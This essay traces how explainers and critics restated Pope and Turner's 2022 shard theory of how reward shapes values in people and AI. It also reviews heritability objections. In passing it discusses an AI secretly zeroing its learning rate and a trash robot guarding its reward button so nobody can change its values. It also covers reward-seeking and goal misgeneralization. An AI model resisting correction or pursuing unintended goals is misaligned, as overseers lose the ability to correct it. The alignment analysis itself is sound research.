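# How third-party summaries of shard theory changed its claims

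## What shard theory claimed in 2022

In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, a hypothesis about how people, and perhaps trained AI systems, come to have values. In their account, reward builds up many separate influences on a learning brain's decisions, called shards, rather than one overall goal. Each shard becomes active in situations like those in which it formed, and a person's values are their shards taken together. Pope and Turner's interest in human values came from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want, and they thought that AI training and human learning had much in common.

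Other researchers soon wrote explainers and rebuttals, and their versions of the theory do not always match the original. Some of the differences arose because the 2022 texts contain more than one wording of the same idea.

The theory relies on reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. A learner, or agent, acts in an environment and sometimes receives a number, the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent to make actions that preceded high reward more likely in similar situations. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and learning changes its numerical weights. Brains appear to do something comparable. Sugar on the tongue activates inborn circuits, and their activity changes which thoughts and actions come up next time. Many thoughts and actions precede any one reward, and credit assignment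 is the part of learning that selects which ones to strengthen.

Pope was a PhD student at Oregon State University when AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI risk research, interviewed him about the theory. Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). CHAI's short notice *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) described the theory as starting from neuroscience, in particular from reinforcement learning and predictive processing, the view that the brain constantly predicts its own input. The theory's texts are blog posts. *Shard Theory* (2022), by Pope, Turner, Charles Foster and Logan Smith, collects twelve of them on the forum LessWrong. The central statement is *The shard theory of human values*, which Pope and Turner published on 4 September 2022. Two essays by Turner alone supply much of the rest: *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), from July,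 and *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), from December.

### The baby and the juice

Pope and Turner began the September post with three assumptions about the brain. The first is that most of its circuitry starts out locally random, with the genome fixing the large-scale layout and learning setting the detailed wiring. The second is that the brain builds a world model, a learned internal picture of its surroundings, by predicting what it will experience next and correcting its errors. The third is that inborn reward circuits strengthen the thoughts and actions that led to reward. They considered all three assumptions fairly mainstream, though critics would contest the first.

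They then supposed that one inborn circuit produces reward when the taste buds register sugar and the baby is hungry. When a hungry baby picks up a pouch of apple juice and sips, the circuit fires. This is a reinforcement event, in which reward strengthens the computations that led to it, so she is a little more likely to reach for a pouch the next time one lies in front of her. At this stage she has a reflex to move her arm towards a juice pouch if it is in the middle of her visual field. Juice behind her back doesn't affect her behaviour, because nothing in her brain represents it.

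As her world model develops, she begins to represent juice in the room even when she cannot see it. One day she happens to turn round, sees the pouch, and grabs it by the old reflex. The reward strengthens the turn as well as the grab. Because her brain was representing juice behind her just before she turned, turning round becomes linked to that representation. After many repetitions, her juice-seeking depends on a concept of juice in her world model and no longer only on what she sees.

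Planning develops from the same learning process. The baby has learned to predict the results of her movements, so she can begin to choose movements by their predicted results, and reward strengthens that habit too. By this time she has other shards. If she keeps turning back and forth between the juice and a friendly adult, she reaches neither, so a workable plan has to reconcile the two pulls. Pope and Turner described this process as bidding, where a bid is a shard's push for or against a plan the agent is considering. The juice shard bids for plans that the world model predicts will end in drinking juice, and it may bid against plans without juice. Although they used the word "bidding", they denied that shards are full subagents.

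Shard theory's definition of a shard of value is based on this story. A shard consists of the context-dependent computations that descend from similar past reinforcement events, so the juice shard includes the reflex, the turn and the later bids. In other words, a shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like those where reward strengthened it.

"The shard theory of human values" did not formally define a shard. Its informal definition relied on the word "similar", but the post gave no rule for deciding whether a baby rewarded for juice and for milk has one shard or two. It also offered no way to measure whether a given network contains shards. The post presented the juice story as speculation about mechanism and warned that it omitted the usual hedges for brevity, not to convey certainty.

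### Claim 1: Reward strengthens the computations that led to it and need not be the agent's aim

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* argued that a capable agent trained by reinforcement learning will not necessarily want reward. He thought many people had concluded that it would because textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise reward. Reward, he wrote, "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", meaning that it shapes how the agent thinks, whether or not the agent comes to pursue it.

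Turner asked the reader to imagine eating pizza with friends after work. The thoughts that led to the first bite were about the company, the nearby shop and the slice within reach, not about reward. The taste then produced reward, and credit assignment made some of those thoughts more likely in future. If the diner had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought, and a person with enough such experiences could come to seek reward for its own sake. Turner therefore allowed that reward-seekers can exist but denied that they are the default.

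The simplest policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, makes the mechanics visible. Suppose that an agent takes action *a* in situation *s* and then collects total reward *R*. The algorithm changes the network's weights θ by

Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action, and α is a small step size. The gradient, ∇, is the direction of change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. Reward only multiplies the step, so a larger reward makes the step larger and a negative reward reverses it. The network can improve under this rule without representing *R*, though the rule doesn't prevent it from learning to.

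Turner later corrected half of the claim. On 15 November 2022 he added a note that, in policy-gradient methods, reward does not in general reinforce the computations that came before it, and he rewrote the essay to say instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. As the formula shows, the gradient changes any weight that would make the action more likely, including weights that had little to do with producing it. This slightly weakens the pizza argument, which assumes that credit assignment can act only on the thoughts the diner actually had. Turner nonetheless returned to the old wording in the December essay, writing of reward reinforcing the computations that produced an action. In September 2023 he narrowed the July essay further, to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly without planning through a learned model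 of the environment.

### Claim 2: Values are contextually activated

The summary at the top of the September post describes human values as "sets of contextually activated heuristics" shaped by crude, inborn reward circuitry. "Contextually activated" means that a value influences decisions in some situations and not in others. Heuristics are rules of thumb, and because of that word, some readers later came to believe that the theory reduces values to such rules.

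The same post also defines a value more broadly, as any contextual influence on decision-making. CHAI used this definition in its notice and illustrated it with a friend's smile. The smile triggers reward, which strengthens thoughts such as the decision to tell a joke, and a friendship shard begins to form. Turner kept to the broader wording in December, in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. He wrote that to value doing well at school is to have something in one's decision-making that, across a range of contexts, favours plans leading to learning, good grades and the respect of classmates. He added that such values have no single overall strength.

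"Context" here means mental context, the signals a circuit receives from the rest of the brain. A shard for a friend can therefore activate even when the friend is a thousand miles away, if something brings him to mind.

Pope and Turner used the idea to explain a puzzle from the philosopher Peter Singer. Most people would ruin their clothes to save a child drowning in a pond, but they feel much less urge to donate the cost of those clothes to save a distant child. If people's shards for helping others formed mostly when they could see the other person, those shards should activate most strongly at the pond. The explanation fits, but the behaviour was already known, and an inborn response to visible distress would also produce it.

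### Claim 3: The reinforcement schedule determines which shards form

Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward should be used to supply a reinforcement schedule rather than to encode an objective. A reinforcement schedule determines which situations are rewarded during training, how strongly, and in what order.

In the December essay, Turner gave the example of a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs and first gives it a treat just for lifting its front paws. She gives the treat because of the behaviour it leads to, so someone who inferred her goal from what she rewarded would get it wrong.

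An agent's final values depend on the order of its experiences, because each update changes an agent that earlier updates have already shaped. This is called path dependence. Someone who has learned to run from wolves and then has a frightening encounter with a bear can easily learn to run from large furry animals in general, while someone without the earlier lesson might learn something else. Turner concluded that designers should keep the reward button away from an AI until it can foresee what pressing the button would do to it, for much the same reason that parents keep cocaine away from a baby. He also thought that reward early and midway through training deserved the most care, because a superintelligent system that did not want to change could secretly set its own learning rate to zero.

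"Determines" is still a little too strong, because Turner acknowledged that the choice of algorithm would substantially affect which values grow. He also said he had not yet analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. That is a large omission for anyone applying the theory to chatbots, since pretraining supplies most of the concepts a shard could attach to.

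### Claim 4: Most shards concern things in the world model, not reward or sensation

The baby's juice shard bids for plans that she predicts will lead to juice, but not necessarily for plans that would set off the sugar circuit by other means. Turner made the same point about machines in *Reward is not the optimization target*. In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can. While the robot works, its network is mostly processing trash and cans, so its learned decisions come to depend on them. Turner saw no reason why the robot should seize the button when it later discovers it, because past training had strengthened thoughts about trash and none about the button.

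Turner's December essay gives the human example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade. It attributes the act to loyalties built by past reinforcement, even though the act is very unlikely to bring him further reward.

A standard reply, called the selection argument, is that training keeps whatever earns high reward, so it will produce agents that want reward. This infers what the trained agent will want from what training rewards, without tracing the learning process. Turner answered that evolution selected for reproductive fitness but did not produce people who aim at it. He also described an agent that gets reward only on reaching a goal, which happens to be the only red object in training. High reward, reaching the goal and reaching something red then always occur together, so selection equally favours agents that care about any of the three. It cannot explain why the agent should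 care about reward in particular.

But the reasoning doesn't guarantee that the agent will care about the goal either. It might learn to seek red objects and skillfully keep seeking them in places where the goal is blue. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means that in new situations the agent competently pursues a goal other than the one training was meant to instil.

Turner himself qualified the claim with the word "most". He expected intelligent agents to develop some weaker, secondary concern with reward, and he granted that some people care about it strongly. In a footnote, he wrote that he thought most people who were not really hungry would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. That concession is in some tension with the trash robot example. He also said that he held his model of how such motives arise weakly.

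### Claim 5: Shards combine into more coherent agency that can protect its values

An agent whose shards keep undoing each other's work gets less of what each shard steers towards. Pope and Turner expected that learning would remove the cruder conflicts, such as the baby's turning back and forth, and that a reflective agent would deliberately remove more. The end point might be a values handshake, in which the shards reach an agreement, through reflection, on a stable set of goals.

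Turner thought such agreements could require little sacrifice. Someone who likes bananas and apples can buy both in one trip to the shop. By analogy, he suggested in the December essay, a power-seeking value in an AI could give human-friendly values half the weight in the AI's final goals while giving up less than half of what it would otherwise get. He also thought an AI's concern for people could lose out if it influenced too few decisions, as a fear of spiders might if it became active only when a spider was in view. On reflection, someone with that fear may decide that spiders are interesting and go to exposure therapy to get rid of it.

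Under shard theory, an agent protects its values through ordinary planning. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the trash robot, once it understands its own training, can predict that pressing the reward button would gradually make it care about the button, and that less trash would then reach the can. It currently cares about putting trash in the can, so it leaves the button alone. Turner suspected that people avoid wireheading, the direct stimulation of their own reward circuits, for the same reason. Pope added in a footnote that the AI would probably still want control over the button, to stop anyone else from changing its values. A robot with badly chosen values would also want to protect them, so the claim gives as much reason for worry as for comfort.

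All of shard theory's claims in 2022 relied on everyday examples, without a model of how bids add up to a decision. Turner set aside the question of whether several values in one agent combine as he described.

### Claim 6: Training might instil wanted values without a perfect reward function

The September post was about people and deliberately left out conclusions about alignment. Those conclusions appeared in other posts in the series, including a speculative story about training an AI to care about diamonds, and most fully in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*.

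The title refers to a common way of dividing the alignment problem. Outer alignment means specifying an objective that captures what people want, and inner alignment means getting the trained agent to pursue that objective. Turner criticized a strict version of this plan, in which the objective must be so accurate that a very capable agent could search for its highest possible score and still do what people want. He was 95 percent confident that any such objective would give some inputs high scores for the wrong reasons, and an agent that cares about the score has every incentive to look for them. He proposed using reward to build an agent that cares about the intended outcome itself, such as making diamonds, and so has no use for a plan that only looks as if it will produce them. The reward function could then be crude, provided that it instilled the right values.

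Turner's main evidence came from humans. People's reward circuitry does not accurately represent anything worth wanting. He cited a woman whose pain-relief brain electrode also produced intense pleasure, and who neglected her family to spend whole days pressing the switch. Yet people with circuitry like hers grow up to love their families. He argued that human values are inner alignment failures relative to that circuitry, and that they are the only human-compatible values anyone has ever observed.

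He was careful to call this a clue. Human values did not come from a perfect objective, but that does not show that they could not have. Humans are also a single case. Children have inborn reward circuits and a long upbringing, and an AI's learning algorithm may generalise differently from a brain even where the rewards are alike.

Dropping the perfect reward function did not solve the problem either. Turner thought that an AI with many values would be less likely to succeed totally, but also less likely to fail totally, because human-friendly values could have some influence among the others. He wrote that below some threshold, an AI's concern for people would bring them no benefit. He had not yet worked out which set of motives would be good enough, and he named predicting how an AI will generalise from its rewards as the bottleneck. An AI that earns reward whenever it makes someone smile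 might come to care about people's happiness or just about smiles, and in 2022 neither he nor Pope had a method for predicting which.

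## Introductory summaries and what they kept

David Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022), one of the earliest explainers, defined the field by claim 3, the unsolved part of the 2022 theory, which concerned predicting an agent's values from its training. Udell described shard theory as a research program on how reinforcement schedules relate to the values that learners acquire. He hoped that researchers would one day be able to say, before training began, which values a given schedule would produce.

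### An overview older than the original

Udell published on 11 August 2022, more than three weeks before Pope and Turner's September post. He worked in Team Shard, a group within SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and all four people who wrote the LessWrong series gave him feedback. So where his wording differs from the September post, he was describing shared work that the others had not yet written up, rather than misreporting the post.

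Udell's example uses a baby with a lollipop instead of a juice pouch, and he was more specific than Pope and Turner about credit assignment. He suggested that an inborn circuit might strengthen every computation that ran in the last thirty seconds, except those already running just before that. Such a crude rule would strengthen a twitch as well as a reach. But twitching doesn't reliably bring more lollipops, so the twitch gains little further strength and survives at most as a tic. Udell concluded that a simple learner acquires many values at once, because anything it can represent that helps it get a little more reward will gain some influence on its behaviour.

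Claims 1 and 2 remain intact. Udell argues that people don't simply aim for reward, since most avoid heroin although they know how strongly it would activate their reward circuits. He says they foresee that a strengthened drug shard would leave nothing for their other values. He also describes a student who turns down the best law school that accepted him because he fears it would feed his egotism. One commenter fairly objected that any agent with foresight protects its current goals, whether those goals came from bargaining shards or from some other process. The examples count against the idea that people simply want reward, but they don't show that anything inside a person bargains.

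Claim 4 is weaker in the overview than in the September post. Udell called learned values "proxies" for reinforcement, which describes them by their relation to reward, whereas the baby in Pope and Turner's example has a shard about juice itself. Udell also left open whether all shards use one world model or some have their own.

Udell's summary, by contrast, expanded claim 5. It says that large shards become clever enough to "scheme at" one another and to get round smaller ones in their way. If they bargained perfectly, the whole agent would behave roughly as if it were maximising a single utility function, a ranking of possible worlds from worse to better. Pope and Turner denied in September that shards are full subagents, but Udell's summary, on which both had given feedback, had already described shards as scheming, so readers who thought of shards as little people had some support from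 within the project.

On claim 6, Udell expected that an AI might learn a few human values alongside "a lot of other random alien nonsense shards". The human values would then bargain on people's behalf, and he thought even a small share of the future would be worth a great deal. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who had also given feedback, replied that the AI might instead make itself more coherent by crushing those values, much as people try to rid themselves of a taste for junk food. Udell had no guarantee against this. He hedged the theory as a whole in his conclusion, writing that the attempt was "probably not going to pan out", so anyone who quoted only his section on alignment would miss that hedge.

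Turner liked the overview but thought it went too fast for new readers, and described it as closer to "shard theory 201" than to a first course. He also warned against explaining just any behaviour with "a shard made me do it", because a shard can act only in contexts that activate it. In experiments, people obey cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat, but nobody gets the same result with a dog or a bright blue painting. Turner's explanation was that the man activates deference shards that formed around similar figures. He wrote that, under shard theory, it would be surprising if ordinary people became especially deferential around chihuahuas.

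The warning makes clear that the theory is supposed to rule things out, which readers can miss if they read the overview quickly. The example is a weak test, though, because every other account of obedience also rules out deference to chihuahuas, and Turner inferred the reinforcement history from the behaviour he wanted to explain. A stronger test would start from a known training history and predict behaviour that nobody had yet seen.

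### Two theories under one name

Turner offered such a test three months later, in reply to Jacy Reese Anthis, who had read several of the posts without understanding the overall idea. On 16 November 2022 Anthis proposed that "shard theory" refers to four things in sequence. The Shard Hunch is that people's behaviour is reasonably well aligned with their many shards, so perhaps something similar can work for AI. The Shard Question asks how the brain does this and how designers could use the answer. The Shard Theory will be the list of things the brain does, and the Shard Insight will be the corresponding list of things to do when training an AI. Pope and Turner's three assumptions about the brain were early entries on the Shard Theory list, and "Reward is not the optimization target" supplied one for the Shard Insight list.

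Anthis's scheme is mostly a framework to which claims could be added. Of the six claims, the scheme itself includes only contextual activation, since he explained shards as contextual influences on decisions. He thought it was accurate to include so few claims because, in his view, Pope and Turner were developing a language in which someone could later state a falsifiable theory, much as causal diagrams had let researchers state theories about cause and effect.

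Turner partly agreed. He wrote that calling the present version a theory "may have been a mistake", but he thought it already made some informal predictions. One testable prediction concerned a network that learns to solve mazes in which the exit is red and always somewhere in the right half. Turner expected the network to learn more than a single search for the exit. One part of it might favour moving right and another might favour red things. The network would then still go right in a maze with nothing red, and it would go to red squares when it could see them.

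Anthis also suggested that the September post could replace "shard" with "value", in the dictionary sense, and lose very little, but the change would leave out small and unendorsed motives. Pope and Turner preferred the term "donut shard" because most people wouldn't list donuts among their values. Byrnes had found the same problem in Udell's overview and proposed "desires" instead. One person replied to him with the example of a reluctance to take COVID tests, learned after a positive result had led to lonely isolation. They counted this as a value under the theory's definition but conceded that such a broad definition had "a real cost".

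A larger confusion concerned the theory's name. Pope and Turner had complained in September that people also used "shard theory" for lessons about AI, and had asked them to say "insights from shard theory" instead. Anthis took this to mean that shard theory did not include AI alignment, which he expected to confuse many people. Turner replied that he hadn't meant to imply that. He distinguished a shard theory of human values from a shard theory of AI, which studies how values form in deep learning.

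Anthis then asked which of the two the name "shard theory" meant on its own. Turner answered that it "unfortunately" depended on context. If he told colleagues that he was working on shard theory, he meant AI. In "Shard theory predicts that humans do X", the name meant the human theory, and in "the shard theory posts" it meant both. He admitted that his explanation was still somewhat ambiguous.

No summariser created this confusion, but it makes it harder to tell which claims a finding would weaken. Proof that genes fix many human values would damage the theory of human values, but it would not change how policy-gradient training updates a network's weights. Findings about either people or AI could weaken Claim 6, because Turner's main evidence for what might work in AI came from people.

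### Claims that need no shards

Leon Lang, who was also in the SERI MATS programme, made a finer division in January 2023. In *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* he argued that it is a mistake to ask whether one agrees with shard theory, because the name covers a bag of claims that readers should judge one at a time. He listed ten, and six of them can do without shards:

- People learn most of their values during their lifetimes.
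- Alignment researchers should study how they do so.
- The whole course of training determines how an agent behaves, and pressure towards high reward is a poor guide to it.
- Reward is a tool for shaping an agent and need not describe the finished goal.
- Reinforcement learning produces agents that act on learned drives, without searching for whatever an internal grader scores highest.
- Advanced AI may not reason purely from outcomes.

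The other four claims concern shards directly. Lang defined a shard as a set of contextually activated computations that helped bring reward in the past. He then wrote that shards are inactive most of the time, that they use a world model to pursue coherent plans together, and that they may reach a values handshake late in training.

Lang fully agreed with two of the ten claims, one about studying people and one about the course of training, and neither requires shards. He tentatively accepted the claim about lifetime learning and the definition of a shard, and took no position on the other six. One can therefore accept much of Turner's argument about reward without believing that a network contains shards. Turner had similarly told Anthis that the July essay on reward doesn't necessarily predict separate contextual influences inside a trained network.

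Splitting up the theory improved claim 3. Lang wrote that an agent's behaviour depends on its starting weights, the learning algorithm, the order of its tasks and its environment, as well as the reward function. This includes Turner's own caveat about the choice of algorithm.

Elsewhere Lang was more definite than the original. In his description of a trained network, each active shard independently adds to or subtracts from the score of every possible action, and the network converts the totals into probabilities. In symbols, with bᵢ(a, s) for shard *i*'s contribution to action *a* in situation *s*,

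π(a | s) = exp(Σᵢ bᵢ(a, s)) / Σₐ′ exp(Σᵢ bᵢ(a′, s))

If one shard adds 1 to the score of reaching for juice, the odds of that action against any action whose score stays the same rise by a factor of about 2.7. This gives "bid" an exact meaning that experimenters could look for in a network. Pope and Turner had not committed to this meaning, and Lang later called his version more specific than the one in Lawrence Chan's nine-thesis distillation of the theory.

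Lang's definition also has its own problem. He noticed that reward can strengthen a useless action that happened to come just before it. Because his definition requires a shard's computations to have been useful, the strengthened action belongs to no shard. Pope and Turner's definition would include it, because they only require that the computations descend from similar reinforcement events. Lang's wider complaint, that a definition names part of what a network has learned but predicts nothing by itself, applies to both definitions.

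Lang had not read Chan's distillation, published a month earlier, because he wanted to keep his own account more independent. The two summaries are therefore useful checks on each other, although Turner had commented on an early draft of Lang's. When Lang did read Chan's, he posted a list of what his own had left out or underplayed: the planner (the part of the agent that shards try to influence), the point that not every shard is an agent, path dependence, and the emphasis on shards caring about things in the world model rather than sensations. The last of these is the core of claim 4, and Lang's post had underplayed it despite listing ten claims.

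### The theory in a paragraph

Shorter texts had to leave out much more. The table compares three of them with the six claims: the notice by CHAI; an encyclopaedia entry on the Alignment Forum by Udell, Noosphere89 and other contributors; and *What is shard theory?*, an entry for AISafety.info, a site that answers newcomers' questions. Claim 1 has two rows because the summaries treated its two halves differently.

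| Claim | CHAI | Udell and Noosphere89 | *What is shard theory?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. Reward strengthens what led to it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1b. Reward need not be the agent's aim | No | No | No |
| 2. Contextual activation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. The schedule determines which shards form | Reinforcement events only | Yes, as "training variables" | Yes, including the order of experiences |
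| 4. Most shards concern things in the world model | Only through an example | No | Only through examples |
| 5. Shards combine and protect their values | No | Negotiation only | Negotiation among "subagents" |
| 6. Wanted values without a perfect reward function | No | Mentions a "scheme" for alignment | Wanted values, with nothing on imperfect rewards |

The summaries all keep contextual activation, perhaps because it fits into two words, and the first half of claim 1. They drop claim 4 and the second half of claim 1 first, and these parts distinguish shard theory from the view that trained agents will want reward. They may be hard to keep because newcomers need to know that view before its denial makes sense. Without them, a short summary conveys little more than that rewarded behaviour recurs in similar situations, which a psychologist could fairly call conditioning.

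CHAI's omissions are the easiest to defend because its notice announced a post that was only about people. However, CHAI describes the friendship shard as acting "when the friend is nearby", which is narrower than the original, where thinking of an absent friend is enough.

*What is shard theory?* is longer and keeps both meanings of the name, with separate headings for human values and for AI. It also reports a plan to use interpretability tools, which examine a network's inner workings, to find out which shards are present and when training strengthens them. But it describes every shard as a subagent with its own goals. Udell had attributed scheming only to large shards, and he and Noosphere89 wrote only that shards "can be" sophisticated enough to model as negotiators. Without that limit, even the baby's first reflex towards juice would count as an agent. This changes the original claim,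 although Udell's talk of negotiation had made the change easy to make.

The shortest summary is a question from AXRP's introduction to its interview with Pope: would superhuman AI look like "ruthless coherent utility optimization" or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires"? The question works well as an opening for a long conversation, but as a summary it keeps claim 2 and presents it as opposed to claim 5, in which the mishmash gradually becomes more coherent.

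Some later readers relied on summaries of the theory. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?*, an appraisal based on psychology and neuroscience, describes the September post as long and dense and tests Chan's nine theses instead. One position it attributes to shard theory from those theses is that there is no need to worry about goal misgeneralization, because shards make it possible to understand how reward and training data produce behaviour. Turner, however, had called predicting how they produce behaviour the bottleneck.

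## Critics from genetics and psychology: are values learned from scratch?

Geoffrey Miller, a professor of evolutionary psychology, based his criticism on the September post itself. He objected to its first assumption, that most of the brain's circuitry starts out locally random. In *The heritability of human values* (2022), he called shard theory a relatively "Blank Slate" theory, meaning one in which the mind starts out nearly empty and most of a person's values come from experience. He thought decades of research on twins and adopted children had already refuted such theories.

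### What heritability measures

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within some population, that genetic differences account for. If V_P is the total variance of the trait and V_G is the part that comes from genetic differences, then

H² = V_G / V_P

The result lies between 0 and 1. Researchers often estimate it from twins, because identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. In the simplest method, they double the difference between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins. If identical twins correlated at 0.6 on a measure of religiosity and fraternal twins at 0.4, the measure's heritability would be about 0.4. Growing up in the same family would account for another 0.2 of the variation, and everything else, including measurement error, would account for the remaining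 0.4.

Miller's broadest figure came from a 2015 meta-analysis of 2,748 papers, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. Average heritability was 0.49, and the shared family environment typically had negligible effects. For political values, he cited a 2021 review that put heritability at about 40 percent. A meta-analysis of 134 studies gave a similar figure for the five main personality traits. Miller counted this as evidence about values because extraverts, for example, place more value on company.

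He also argued that heritability tends to rise as people grow up. His clearest case was intelligence, whose heritability rises from about 20 percent in infancy to 80 percent in adulthood, but intelligence isn't a value. The evidence on traits closer to values was mixed. One study found that the heritability of helpful behaviour rose between the ages of two and seven, while a meta-analysis of personality found that heritability fell slightly with age.

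### From heritability to a blank slate

Miller's argument against shard theory has five steps:

1. People inherit a few crude reward circuits and learn the rest of their values.
2. The inherited circuits are much the same in everyone, and genes do most of their work before birth.
3. Differences between people's values must therefore come from family, culture and other experience.
4. If so, heritability should be low, and it should fall as experience accumulates.
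5. Studies find moderate heritability that often rises with age, so the theory is wrong about people.

Step 1 is close to the original, which described the reward circuitry as "crude". Miller had not overlooked that circuitry, but he pointed out that even the most radical behaviourists accepted a few inborn rewards. The fact that shard theory also includes some therefore does not answer his criticism.

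Miller added step 2. He wrote that the circuits were "presumably universal across humans", but this isn't one of Pope and Turner's three assumptions, and the argument fails without it. Suppose one baby inherits a stronger response to sugar than another. The same juice gives her more reward, so she develops a stronger juice shard. Her liking for juice is heritable even though she learned it.

Pope made the same point in his reply. He asked why reward circuitry should be constant across people, and cited the domestication of foxes as a sign that it varies between individuals, since otherwise breeders would have had nothing to select. He guessed that genes explain about half the variance in a given trait, including values, which is almost exactly Miller's average. The blank-slate reading distorts the theory, but Pope and Turner's wording invited it, and Pope conceded that "in hindsight, we should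 have been more clear about this".

Miller's evidence from brain imaging has a similar problem. He cited studies showing genetic influence on wiring throughout the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and took them to contradict the first assumption. Steven Byrnes replied that the word "locally" is important in that assumption. Designers give an image-recognition network a lot of structure before training, such as which layers connect and how nearby pixels relate, but it still has to learn what a dog looks like. Genes might likewise determine the cortex's large-scale wiring, while the detail is learned.

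Pope added that the genome, at about three billion base pairs, is too small to specify most of what an adult brain contains. The genome's size supports the assumption less than it seems to. Someone pointed out in the same discussion that a short program can generate a long and meaningful output. Miller thought the genome also relies on regularities in the environment. He wrote that lungs need oxygen to grow properly, but that it would be peculiar to say they learn their structure from the air.

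### Heritable without being hardcoded

Turner had already answered a similar objection from GeneSmith, a LessWrong user who argued that twin studies show that some human biases are "hardcoded" in the genome. Turner replied that mathematical ability is probably heritable too, although evolution had little reason to build circuits for mathematics. People might instead inherit better learning settings in the brain regions that end up doing mathematics, or small differences in how neurons there first connect. He expected similar explanations for biases.

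Two other examples from the discussion of Miller's essay show how much "heritable" and "hardcoded" can differ. Playing basketball seems to be heritable, perhaps mostly because height is. Genes build feet, but having two feet has a heritability close to zero because most people who lack a foot lost it through accident or illness.

Turner's reply shows that a heritable value need not be hardcoded. A twin study would give the same heritability estimate whether genes specified a value directly or only changed how the person learned it. Sasha Gusev, a critic of twin studies quoted in *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*, has argued that twin models also count interactions between genes and the shared family environment as heritability. If shard theory is right, we should expect many such interactions, since genes affect how rewarding a child finds juice and the family decides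 how much juice is available.

But the reply answers only part of the wider objection. Pope said that shard theory doesn't strongly predict any particular level of heritability and probably rules out only extreme genetic determinism. If so, Miller's figures can neither refute nor support the theory.

Inherited settings also don't obviously explain the content of a value. It is fairly easy to see how faster learning in one brain region could improve someone's mathematics, but much harder to see how it could make them religious. Byrnes imagined a girl whose inborn reward function disposes her towards authoritarianism. She hears no authoritarian arguments during a sheltered childhood, but they appeal to her when she meets them as an adult. This would explain why heritability might rise with age, but Byrnes said it was an open question what kind of reward function could create that disposition.

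GeneSmith, who liked the theory, concluded that it needed an account of how genes influence the formation of values. He also asked how closely an AI's learning settings would have to match a person's for it to share human values. This is a fair objection to claim 6, which relies on the human example. If human values depend heavily on inherited learning settings, designers might have to reproduce those settings too.

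Miller and Turner also disagreed about the fear of death. An earlier essay in the series had argued that the genome can't scan a brain to find its concept of death, and so can't wire fear directly to that concept. Miller answered that genomes never need to scan anything, and that by this reasoning evolution could not have produced a spine or a retina. He was attacking a claim Turner had not made. Turner agreed that evolution had made people afraid in situations where death seems likely, and denied only that genes can specify a circuit that fires if and only if someone is thinking about death.

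Miller still objected to this narrower claim. He said that scientists can't explain how genes build a finger either, so the difficulty of imagining a genetic route to an abstract fear is no evidence against one. Turner replied with an example he admitted was made up. Adult frogs might learn to recognise a dangerous undercurrent that has no distinctive look or feel. Evolution might be unable to give them an inborn fear of it, and a biologist who saw all their other useful fears would never notice that this one was missing. By this reasoning, well-adapted behaviour can neither refute nor confirm Turner's claim.

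### What is innate about disgust

Byrnes believed that the assumption about learning from scratch had come largely from his own work, and told Miller that the idea had been through a "game of telephone". He found another example in Lawrence Chan's nine-thesis summary of shard theory. Byrnes's model divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch and an inborn part that steers it. Chan had written that in this model the steering part contains complex drives such as disgust and awe, whereas shard theory holds that genes can hardcode only rewards, learning algorithms and a few reactions to stimuli. Byrnes called the contrast confused, because he more or less accepted the same limit.

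Byrnes separated disgust into three parts. The reaction is inborn. The concept of disgust is learned as part of the world model. The triggers, the things a particular person finds disgusting, are also learned, and he compared them to an extra output trained on top of the world model. Someone who discovers that the stew they are enjoying contains rat can feel sick although the taste hasn't changed. The inborn system also receives tastes and smells directly, so a foul smell can set off the reaction without any learning.

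Once its parts are separated, disgust fits both theories and shows how a partly learned aversion could be heritable. Another participant in the discussion of Miller's essay speculated that some smell receptors might respond strongly to rotting meat, and that people might inherit tendencies in how those receptors are wired to nausea and a disgusted expression. People with different versions of the relevant genes would then differ in how strongly they avoided corpses, even though no gene contained a map of the circuits involved.

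Byrnes thought that awe probably works similarly, but he was unsure about deference to authority. He also said he wouldn't have called the reward circuitry "crude", as Pope and Turner did. He estimated that a full description of it would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes and wants. He thought people learn most of the detail in their values, but that the inborn part is more intricate than the September post suggested.

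### Top-down influences

*Shard theory: is it true for humans?*, a psychological appraisal published under the name ErisApprentice on 14 June 2024, accepted contextual activation. It cited a 2016 experiment by Anderson and colleagues in which people searched for circles of a given colour, and some colours earned them money. The rewarded colours came to capture their attention immediately, and the effect was stronger in people who released more dopamine.

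ErisApprentice's main criticism was that conditioning of this kind works from the bottom up, while people also direct their attention from the top down, according to their goals. For example, someone may start to reach for a juice box but stop because it belongs to a coworker who would be upset, or someone on a diet may choose water instead. A 2002 review by Corbetta and Shulman had proposed a separate brain network for goal-directed attention. ErisApprentice added that people learn a great deal by imitation and from what others tell them, so most of the concepts behind their long-term plans probably don't come from direct experience.

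The juice examples are weak evidence against the original theory. The baby in Pope and Turner's example already makes plans, and concern for the coworker could be another shard. The person who seeks exposure therapy in Turner's spider example also acts from the top down, so the theory already included some influence of this kind.

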